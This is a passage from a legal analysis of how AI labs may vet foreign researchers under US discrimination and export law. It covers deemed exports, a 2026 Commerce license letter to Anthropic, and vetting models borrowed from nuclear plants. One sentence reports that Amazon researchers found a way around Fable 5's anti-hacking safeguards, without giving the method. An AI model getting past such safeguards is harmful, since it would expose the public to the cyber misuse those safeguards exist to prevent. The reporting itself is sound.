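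The lab could ask every applicant whether they have done research for any foreign military or still have obligations to one. This would identify a Beihang graduate who worked on missile guidance, but not one who studied civil engineering. It would also identify the Israeli veteran, and the lab would have to assess his or her answer in the same way.

**Talent programs.** China and other countries pay researchers abroad to bring expertise home or to take a second job there. Membership in such a program is the easiest of these criteria to defend, because the researcher chose to join and membership can conflict directly with her employer's interests. In California, a rejected researcher might argue that the program is an organization promoting the interests of a national origin group, but a government recruitment program does not fit that description well.

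The lab should still base the rule on the conflict of interest. A ban on undisclosed paid work for any foreign government body would also cover an American secretly paid by a French state laboratory. A rule that bars only members of Chinese programs, including those who left years ago, exposes the lab to a claim that it tolerates the same conflict in other people.

Title VII does not protect political affiliation, so the main federal risk in refusing access to members of the Chinese Communist Party is a disparate impact claim, since nearly all the party's members are Chinese. Title VII has a Cold War exception that allows employers to act against members of the Communist Party of the United States and of groups that the Subversive Activities Control Board ordered to register, but it does not name the Chinese party, and the board closed in 1973. In California, an active member could also have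 a claim under the law protecting political activity.

Just Security describes a federal rule on arms exports that could serve as a model for all these checks. The rule does not prohibit access because of nationality alone. Employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing dealings with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. This is better than excluding people by passport. But the arms rule has federal authority behind it, and a lab that adopted the same test voluntarily would have to justify each part under discrimination law. The riskiest part is continuing contact with nationals, since it covers almost anyone who keeps in touch with family in those countries.

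Employers that hand these judgments to software can still face discrimination claims. California's regulations on automated decisions define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and they treat the presence or absence of bias testing as relevant to a discrimination claim. A vendor that scores researchers for foreign ties may also be liable, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that some companies acting as an employer's agent are directly liable under the FEHA.

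### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the EEOC told its offices to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Since January 2026 its commissioners have also had to approve almost every lawsuit it brings. A lab that bans travel to China is therefore very unlikely to face a federal disparate-impact suit under the current administration.

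The law has not changed for private plaintiffs. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still stated that disparate impact applies to national origin just as disparate treatment does. A researcher must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but when the agency closes the charge, she gets a notice giving her 90 days to sue. She can also sue under California's FEHA, which has its own disparate-impact rules, and the state's Civil Rights Department can still bring cases.

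A rejected applicant loses the EEOC's help. The agency could demand a lab's records on everyone it had vetted, but an applicant does not know how many others failed the same check or where they came from. She will usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before she can see those figures. The agency's retreat makes little difference to claims under Section 1981 and Section 1324b, which require intentional discrimination anyway.

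A lab should be wary of designing its vetting around the current enforcement policy. A later administration could reverse it, and workers have up to three years to file a complaint with the California department. If the policy changes, the lab may still have records of whom it rejected in 2026.

### The campaign against preferring foreign workers

Federal agencies have pulled back from disparate impact enforcement, but they have been pursuing employers that prefer foreign workers to Americans. In February 2025 the EEOC's head, Andrea Lucas, announced that the agency was putting such employers "on notice", according to SHRM, the human resources association. That September the Labor Department began Project Firewall to police the H-1B program with help from the Justice Department and the EEOC (Vorys' *EEOC Focuses on Anti-American Discrimination*).

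In November 2025 the EEOC published a one-page document on discrimination against American workers. Paretti and Asghar of the law firm Littler explain that it defines national origin discrimination to include treating people favorably because they come from a particular country. The document's examples include job advertisements that prefer a certain visa status and companies that lay off idle Americans faster than idle visa holders. According to the National Law Review, the document also rejects several business reasons for preferring foreign workers, including lower labor costs and a belief that people from some countries are more productive.

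In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle a Justice Department claim that it had favored temporary-visa workers over Americans (Stan, *OpenAI settles US claim it favoured visa workers*, 2026). The claim concerned PERM, according to Chowdhury's *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ visa hiring discrimination case* (2026). Under PERM, an employer that wants to sponsor a worker for a green card must usually advertise the job and show that no qualified American is available. Companies often already employ the person they want to sponsor, so they have little reason to attract other applicants. In 2021 Facebook agreed to pay up to $14.25 million, and in 2023 Apple agreed to pay up to $25 million, over claims that they had discouraged Americans from applying, for example by accepting only mailed applications.

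In June 2026 the EEOC also sued three related cleaning companies in Colorado, accusing them of excluding American and non-Hispanic applicants (EEOC, 2026). By October it had sued a recruiting agency, alleging that the agency failed to refer an American to a Silicon Valley company and suggested that only non-Americans need apply (Bensen, *Recruiter for Mountain View company sued over alleged discrimination against American worker*, 2026). In September the administration had ordered agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off US workers (Law360, *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*).

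The agencies' legal position is weaker in some of these cases than their announcements suggest. A preference for visa holders is based on immigration status, which Title VII does not cover under *Espinoza* unless national origin is also involved. The EEOC can try to prove, for example, that a recruiter wanted Indians and used visa status to select them. But a naturalized citizen from India who loses a job to an Indian on an H-1B visa, as Rajaram alleges happened to applicants at Meta, would have a stronger claim under Section 1981 or Section 1324b than under Title VII.

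On August 12, 2026, an administrative law judge held that a discriminatory advertisement does not by itself violate section 1324b and is only evidence in a case about hiring, recruitment or firing. The judge dismissed a complaint by the group US Tech Workers about Boston Consulting Group's part in a Chicago jobs board for H-1B holders. Thirteen House Republicans asked the Attorney General to review the decision, but he let it stand, according to IANS's *H-1B job ads not inherently discriminatory, US Justice Department upholds ruling* (2026). Title VII does forbid advertisements that state a preference based on national origin, so a similar advertisement could still violate that act.

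The EEOC's definition also protects foreign researchers. If favoring someone because she comes from India is illegal, so is distrusting someone because he comes from China. He can sue even if the agency has other priorities.

Suppose a lab has two finalists for a job with access to its weights, an American and a Chinese citizen who already works there on an H-1B visa. If the Chinese candidate is clearly the better engineer, the lab may choose her, and should keep the interview scores in case the American complains. If the lab chooses the American because it does not trust Chinese people, it violates Title VII and the FEHA. If the two are equally good and the lab prefers the American only because he is a citizen, an exception in section 1324b allows that, but the exception applies only to that section, and she might still sue under Section 1981.

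## Deemed exports and access to AI models by foreign staff

A lab that hires a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa may still need a government license before it lets her see some of its technology. US export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule can force a lab to keep some foreign staff away from certain work, but it covers fewer people and less technology than many employers assume.

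The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, or Commerce rules, which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or arms rules, which cover weapons and technical data about them. Labs deal mostly with the Commerce rules, though a model that can help design a missile might produce data that falls under the arms rules.

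### What counts as a release

"Technology" roughly means information necessary to develop, produce or use something the rules cover, such as the process for making an advanced chip. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. The regulation, as published on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign engineer may therefore be allowed to run a program even if she is not allowed to read its source code.

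Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a release can happen, so an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard has exported it, even if no file changes hands. But it is a release only if the colleague learns something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one either. If a foreign engineer's account could open a controlled file but she never opened it, the lab has probably not exported anything, although it will need access logs to show this.

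With few exceptions, the Commerce rules do not cover published information or software, meaning material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A lab can discuss a published paper or an openly downloadable model with staff of any nationality. The rules also exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Universities rely heavily on this exclusion, but it is of little use to a lab that keeps its training methods secret.

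### Who is a foreign person, and of which country

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, refugees or people granted asylum. Everyone else is a foreign person, including students, tourists and H-1B workers. An engineer whose asylum application is pending is still a foreign person.

The Commerce rules borrow the term "protected individual" from section 1324b, the immigration provision on citizenship discrimination, but exempt permanent residents separately. A researcher who has held a green card for eight years and never applied for citizenship may have lost her protection under section 1324b, but she is still not a foreign person under the Commerce rules, so the lab needs no deemed-export license for her.

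Under the Commerce rules, a foreign person's nationality is based only on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The arms rules count every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

| Engineer on a US work visa | Country under the Commerce rules | Countries under the arms rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian citizen | Canada | China and Canada |
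| Iranian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany | Germany | Iran and Germany |
| British citizen born in Hong Kong who has never held another citizenship | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |

Neither test depends on birthplace or ancestry. If one of these engineers becomes a US citizen or permanent resident, both sets of rules stop applying to releases to that person in the United States.

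### When a release needs a license

Most commercial technology is not on the Commerce Department's control list, and a lab can usually share it with foreign staff without a license. For listed technology, the lab has to check whether the list requires a license for the employee's country, and then whether an exception applies. According to Just Security, exceptions cover some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

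Each license application covers one person. The lab sends the engineer's résumé, and BIS assesses the risk that the technology will be diverted to someone who should not have it. The lab must keep the engineer away from the controlled work until BIS answers. Under the arms rules, the State Department has a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals.

A willful violation of the Commerce rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Before a foreign hire arrives on an H-1B visa, the lab must also certify in the visa petition whether it needs an export license for the technology it will show the worker.

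### Whether model weights are controlled

The Commerce list briefly included model weights under entry 4E091, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the entry covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS would have presumed against granting licenses.

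The rule set a compliance date of May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation in force since November 19, 2026, completed the rescission and noted that the government had never enforced the rule. The new regulation also removed entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

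No entry on the Commerce Control List now specifically covers model weights, so a lab does not ordinarily need a license to let a foreign engineer work with them. But the weights probably still count as technology under the Commerce Department's export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security could therefore require a license again, either through a new regulation or by writing to a single company, as it did in June 2026.

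### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful model Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way around the safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model to any destination, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement expressly included deemed exports.

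Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered its own foreign employees, who lost access too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and predicted that it would make foreign talent much harder to hire over time.

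The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. It takes effect at once and requires no public notice. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
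- A section of the Commerce rules allows BIS to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

An export control expert said Commerce had never used the first power before, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

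On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions regained access. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a license to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four more days, foreign engineers at Anthropic still needed a license to use Fable 5, the weaker version built for the public, though they no longer needed one for Mythos 5, the company's strongest model.

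Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which ended the requirement for exports "including deemed export or deemed reexport". In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments mentions foreign staff, though their full terms are not public. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

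### Whether the letter reached green card holders

The letter almost certainly did not cover green card holders. Anthropic's statement and most news reports used the phrase "any foreign national", which ordinarily includes them, but Lutnick's letter used "foreign person", a term the Commerce rules define. Harvard Law Review reads the letter as adopting that definition, which excludes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum.

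A lab that received a similar letter and acted on the news coverage would therefore shut out too many people. If it blocked every non-citizen, its green card holders could point out that no federal rule required this. Section 1324b might not apply, because it covers hiring and firing but not access, though the lab could still face a claim under Section 1981. The lab would be safer blocking everyone, including citizens, for the first few hours while it checked its records.

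The definition also limits what such a letter can do for security. The Saudi engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI had a green card, so the same letter to OpenAI would not have kept him away from its models, although it would have kept away a newly arrived Canadian researcher.

### Whether the letter was lawful

A customer who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code, so it is hard to call this a release of the model. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to hosted software was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

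Commerce could reply that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, at least for ordinary use, because a user who asks Fable to fix a bug has not extracted the model, though a million coordinated queries might come close to doing so.

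Another theory is that the model's answers can themselves be technology. Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for building a cyber weapon might be "information necessary" to develop something the rules control. The model plainly releases its answers to the user. This theory could justify blocking certain answers, but it does not fit well with a letter that covered the whole model and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify any controlled item the model would help someone make.

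Both legal powers have problems. The military intelligence rule applies to listed countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The 2018 act allows interim controls and mentions informing a company by letter, but only for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be true of "is informed" letters in general, but it does not settle whether the government had properly identified Anthropic's models as an emerging technology.

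The letter had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's own staff. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat the weights as technology, so giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a release. A foreign employee who only types prompts into the model is in much the same position as a customer. If Commerce had limited the letter to people who handle the weights, most of these objections would not have applied, but the questions about the two legal powers would have remained.

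Anthropic might also have argued that Fable counted as published because so many people used it, but that argument looks weak because the company had given the public only the model's answers and kept its weights secret.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Future plaintiffs will find it hard to get a ruling because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. They would have to argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

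In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether it would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and under what legal authority (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also asked how it would avoid disrupting access for foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". They requested an answer within 30 days.

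The November regulation restricts chips for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it does not answer those questions. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows the government's old position on remote access without entirely reversing it. A lab still cannot look up whether a foreign researcher who prompts an unreleased model is receiving an export. S&P Global reports that Kessler has suggested BIS could restrict other models if their developers stay out of the voluntary review process in the president's June executive order.

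### Why export law does not justify hiring only citizens

Employers have often responded to export rules by advertising jobs for US citizens only. In April 2023 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division warned against this in a fact sheet. It explained that neither the Commerce rules nor the arms rules require or authorize employers to limit jobs to citizens, because green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum can receive controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. It also told employers to keep their export checks separate from the check on a new hire's right to work in the United States.

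General Motors had combined the two. According to the Justice Department, the company required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, although it didn't need to know their foreign citizenship for export purposes. General Motors settled the same month for $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to change its procedures. In earlier settlements, the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 for restricting a document review because of the arms rules, and Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that asked for citizens or, in some cases, permanent residents.

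The department's largest case ended without a ruling on the merits. In August 2023 it accused SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, of refusing between 2018 and 2022 to consider refugees and people granted asylum for jobs. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders, and Musk had written in 2020 that the law required "at least a green card". SpaceX sued in a Texas federal court, arguing that the administrative judge assigned to the case held office unconstitutionally. A federal judge halted the administrative proceedings that November. In February 2025, under the Trump administration, the department moved to drop the case.

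A lab that copied SpaceX would still run a legal risk, because the department did not adopt the company's reading of export law and a rejected refugee could bring a claim under section 1324b or Section 1981.

The two bodies of law conflict less than these cases suggest. Export law defines foreign persons as people whom section 1324b does not protect, so a lab that restricts only them, and only where it needs a license, does not violate that section. If sued under Section 1981 or Title VII, the lab can respond that federal law required the restriction. California's regulations on immigration status are harder to reconcile with export law, because they make an exception only for what federal immigration law requires, which does not include export rules. A federal export requirement would still override a conflicting state rule, but a lab could not use this argument to defend restrictions that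 go beyond the requirement.

The hardest case is a job that consists almost entirely of controlled work. Suppose a lab's preferred candidate is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who would have to wait many months for a license that BIS might refuse. The lab can probably hire someone else if it would pass over any candidate who faced such a delay. If it regularly applies for licenses for Israeli candidates and waits for them, but never applies for Chinese candidates, she could argue that the delay was an excuse. The lab would then need to show that licenses for Chinese citizens were harder to get.

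An employer can also collect less information than GM did. It can ask every new hire whether they are a US citizen or national, permanent resident, refugee or person granted asylum, and accept a single yes or no for the whole list. Only those who answer no need to name their countries of citizenship and permanent residence, along with any past citizenships if the job might involve arms data.

### Technology control plans

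Employers in aerospace and chip manufacturing have long used technology control plans to comply with these rules. A plan sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every lab with foreign staff who might access controlled information should have one.

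An aircraft maker can lock up its controlled drawings, but an AI lab's plan also has to cover controlled information that a model may produce even though nobody had stored it. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging prompts and outputs. A lab would also need rules for handling the outputs. If a tester posts the output of a cyber evaluation in a chat channel, every foreign colleague who reads it may receive an export. The lab could keep such outputs in a separate workspace until someone has checked them.

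They also propose scaling the vetting to the access:

| Staff | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most employees | A check of their status under export law and of government lists of restricted people |
| People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities | A closer review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, the 13 adjudicative guidelines and continuous vetting |

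The second tier's test of travel, personal contacts and financial ties comes from section 126.18 of the arms rules, which the State Department added in 2011. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* sets out the current text. Suppose a British company has US permission to receive missile data, and one of its engineers also holds another nationality. Under this section, the company may be able to share the data with her without further US approval if she has a British security clearance, or if the company has screened her for substantive contacts and she has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

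If the screening finds that an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most heavily restricted countries, including China, the rule presumes a risk of diversion.

The exemption covers only foreign companies and their staff. A U.S. lab can use its screening questions, but a Chinese engineer who passes them still needs a license for any controlled technology that requires one. An engineer who needs no license could still challenge the review under discrimination law, because no federal rule requires the review. The lab would be in a better legal position if it reviewed everyone in the role, including U.S.-born citizens, and considered secret payments or requests for confidential information before family ties.

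The first tier, a status check, has the strongest legal basis because a lab cannot follow the export rules without knowing who is a foreign person. But it does little to find spies, and it would have cleared the Saudi engineer at OpenAI.

### Five researchers and one evaluation

Suppose five researchers at a San Francisco lab are due to test whether an unreleased model can write advanced cyber weapons. The lab's lawyers conclude that the model's answers may contain listed technology that requires a Commerce license for China and, unless an exception applies, for India.

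| Researcher | Export status | Protection from discrimination | Lawful course |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | Not a foreign person; no license | Section 1324b, Title VII, Section 1981 and California law | Same access as any other citizen |
| Saudi permanent resident | Not a foreign person; no license | The same, except that section 1324b may lapse if he delays applying for citizenship | Same access as a citizen |
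| Indian on an H-1B visa | Foreign person; a release counts as an export to India | Title VII and California law; possibly Section 1981; not section 1324b on citizenship | Check for an exception, otherwise apply for a license; give her the other work meanwhile |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Foreign person; a release counts as an export to China | The same as the Indian researcher | Apply for a license or assign someone else to this test; give her the other work |
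| Iranian granted asylum | Not a foreign person; no license | Section 1324b, Title VII, Section 1981 and California law | Same access as a citizen |

A cautious manager is most likely to get the Iranian's case wrong. She can run the test today, while the Indian may have to wait, even though US sanctions on Iran are far heavier than those on India. If the lab took her off the test because of her passport, it could not cite an export rule as the reason. If her asylum application were still pending, the lab would have to treat a release to her as an export to Iran.

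If the test might also produce arms data, both H-1B holders would need State Department approval, and the Chinese researcher would almost certainly not get it. Khawam and Schnabel suggest excluding such staff from work designed to draw out weapons information while letting them keep their general access to the model. This is much easier to defend than removing them from the research team, because it restricts them no more than the rule requires.

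A letter like the one to Anthropic would immediately end the two H-1B holders' access to the whole model and leave the other three unaffected. The lab would have to keep paying the two, because an employer generally owes H-1B workers their full salary even when it has no work for them. It could move them to older models until the government answered. If either received a green card in the meantime, she could return to the new model the same day.

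## When government authority widens what a private employer may do

Export rules can give a lab a legal reason to keep a foreign engineer away from certain work, but they don't let it look into her debts, health or friends. A lab that wants to vet staff as thoroughly as the government does needs the government's involvement. The form of that involvement determines how much the lab's legal position changes.

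| Arrangement | Example | Who decides | What changes for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government vets the person | Security clearance | A federal agency | It can act on a refusal that courts will rarely review |
| A contract requires vetting | Background checks at a NASA laboratory | Usually the agency | It can insist on the check for work under the contract |
| A regulation orders the employer to vet | Private nuclear power plants | The employer | It escapes many of the limits on screening |
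| The government helps informally | Memorandum 11 of June 2026 | The employer | Very little |

### Clearances for contractors

A lab that obtains a facility clearance must show that foreign owners cannot control its decisions, and its most senior manager and its security officer must hold clearances. The lab must also run an insider-threat program and report adverse information about cleared staff to the government. It may read an employee's answers on the SF-86 only to check that the form is complete, so it can't use the clearance process to find out who has been treated for depression.

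More labs can now sponsor staff for clearances than a few years ago. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on Memorandum 11, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Engineers who install and maintain models on those networks will need clearances, but researchers who train the next commercial model generally won't.

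If an agency denies an engineer a clearance, the lab can take him off the classified project. Under *Egan*, he can't ask a court to decide whether the denial was correct, though he may still be able to argue that the agency violated the Constitution. Courts don't defer this much on every security decision. The Fifth Circuit declined to apply *Egan* to a decision about who may enter a building when it heard the claim of Toy, the analyst who lost access to an FBI office, but she lost under Title VII's own security exception.

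### Background checks under a contract

The government can also require checks on contract staff who have no access to classified information. In 2007, scientists and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory near Los Angeles learned that they had to pass the standard background check for federal employees. They worked for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which ran the laboratory for NASA. The government used written forms to ask them about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment for it, and to ask their references for adverse information about matters such as the employee's finances and emotional stability.

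Twenty-eight of them sued, and in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled against them. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, but it found the questions reasonable for a government managing its own operations, especially because the Privacy Act limits what agencies may do with the answers. A private employer that asked applicants about drug treatment before making an offer would violate disability law.

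A Pentagon contract could similarly require checks on the people who run the Pentagon's copy of a model. The reasoning in *Nelson* applies less well if the contract requires checks on everyone at the lab, because the government does not own the lab, and most of the lab's staff do not work for the Pentagon.

An employer also takes a risk if it goes further than the contract requires. NASA required Caltech only to keep anyone who did not complete the check off the site, but Caltech had said it would fire them. At an earlier stage of the case, the Ninth Circuit cited this extra step when it let a temporary order against the checks cover Caltech too. Neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court settled whether Caltech had become a government actor.

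### What nuclear plants must check

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and a federal regulation requires them to vet their workers. That regulation is the closest existing model for a vetting mandate at frontier labs, because in both cases the employer is private and one disloyal employee could do enormous harm.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, tightened the rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization*, it warned operators on September 14 and later issued security orders. The resulting changes included "more thorough employee background investigations", and a later rule made many of the changes permanent (Federal Register, 2009).

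The current text, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers everyone who may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security "by electronic means", even remotely. At a lab, the equivalent would be an engineer who can copy model weights from home. The operator must have "high assurance" that each person is trustworthy and reliable, and before it grants access it must complete these steps:

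1. **Consent.** The person agrees in writing and may review and correct what the operator collects. She can withdraw her consent, but that ends her application, and other operators can find out.
2. **Identity.** The operator verifies her Social Security number and, if she is a foreign national, her immigration status.
3. **Work history.** It contacts every employer from the past year and the main ones from the two years before that. It also finds out why she left each job.
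4. **Credit.** It reviews her full credit history and tries to get foreign records if she has lived abroad.
5. **References.** It asks people outside her family and household about her reputation.
6. **Criminal record.** It sends in her fingerprints and reviews her entire FBI record.
7. **Psychological assessment.** She takes a standard test for signs of mental disorder. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist interviews her if her scores raise concerns or her job is critical to the plant.

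Vetting continues after that. Workers must report arrests promptly. They must also report worrying behavior by colleagues, which yearly training teaches them to recognize. Supervisors review each person every year, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For critical jobs, including those of the plant's network administrators, it repeats those checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five. At least every 31 days, a manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into the plant's most important areas. A lab could copy this list review without a government mandate, since it concerns only who still needs access.

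### The nuclear worker's appeal

An operator that refuses or withdraws access must tell the worker why, let her submit more information and give her an impartial review by managers who were not involved in the decision. She can also request the information behind it, though the operator may remove the names of sources. She has no access during the review. These protections are more than a private employer ordinarily has to give anyone, but less than a contractor's employee gets after a clearance refusal, because the final decision stays inside the company.

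In *Exelon Generation v. Local 15* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules did not prevent a union contract from sending disputes over workers' access to nuclear plants to an outside arbitrator. AI researchers rarely have a union contract, so a law for labs would need to provide its own outside review.

If one plant refuses a worker, no other operator may admit her, even under escort, until she has gone through the full initial process again. If frontier labs shared a record of refusals, one company's mistake could shut a researcher out of her field, because there are only a few such labs.

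### What the nuclear mandate overrides

California's only working nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, belongs to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private company subject to the same state employment laws as OpenAI.

| Check | PG&E, under the federal mandate | A San Francisco lab, on its own authority |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | FBI record; the state's Fair Chance Act exempts jobs for which federal law requires a check | Court records after an offer, followed by the Fair Chance steps |
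| Convictions more than seven years old in an outside report | Probably allowed, because the NRC requires a review of the whole record | Generally forbidden |
| Credit report | Allowed for everyone the rule covers, because the law requires it | Only for certain jobs, such as those with access to trade secrets |
| Psychological test for new staff | Required | After an offer, if job-related and necessary |
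| Repeat psychological test | Required for critical jobs | Very hard to justify without evidence about the person |
| Polygraph screening | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Several of these differences exist because the laws make exceptions for federal requirements. California's exemptions for credit reports and criminal records apply when another law requires the check. The EEOC's disability regulations give employers a defense if another federal law required what they did. PG&E can therefore send a network administrator for a psychological assessment every five years.

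Employers under the mandate still may not discriminate. The NRC's regulation on FBI checks forbids operators to use the results to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age, or to refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal. The FCRA's duties on outside background reports also still apply.

State law still protects nuclear workers where it does not conflict with federal rules. Vera English, a technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job after complaining about radioactive contamination. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal nuclear law did not prevent her from suing under state law for emotional distress.

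### Memorandum 11 and personnel vetting

For frontier labs, the government has so far offered only informal help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. Its only mention of vetting is that the partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". It does not specify which staff the agencies would check, which records they would search or who would make the final decision.

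The deadline fell on October 3, three days after OpenAI's staff found the recorder. No agency appears to have announced a vetting program for AI companies since then, though one could exist without publicity. The memorandum assigned the NSA's part of the work to its AI Security Center, apparently since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA says the center works with industry to counter threats to AI. In September the NSA and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models, another threat the memorandum mentions.

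On December 8 the NSA said it was working with AI labs because foreign intelligence services were targeting their "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not mention vetting in its statement.

Without a new law, agencies can teach a lab's investigators how foreign services recruit scientists and tell them which research institutes are fronts for a foreign army. But private employers generally can't obtain FBI criminal records for hiring unless a statute authorizes it. The Atomic Energy Act does so for nuclear operators, but frontier labs have no equivalent.

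The Privacy Act also limits what agencies may disclose from their files on citizens and permanent residents without the person's written consent. It mostly does not protect people on temporary visas, so an agency could share information about a newly arrived Canadian researcher more easily than about a Saudi with a green card.

The memorandum also can't override discrimination law or California's employment law, and it requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". It gives nobody an enforceable right, so a researcher who lost a job because of an agency's advice could not rely on it to demand a hearing.

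Khawam and Schnabel suggest in Just Security that the government keep its findings and send the lab only a recommendation. This would probably avoid the rules on background reports. If the NSA charged no fee, the lab would probably not have to give the researcher a copy.

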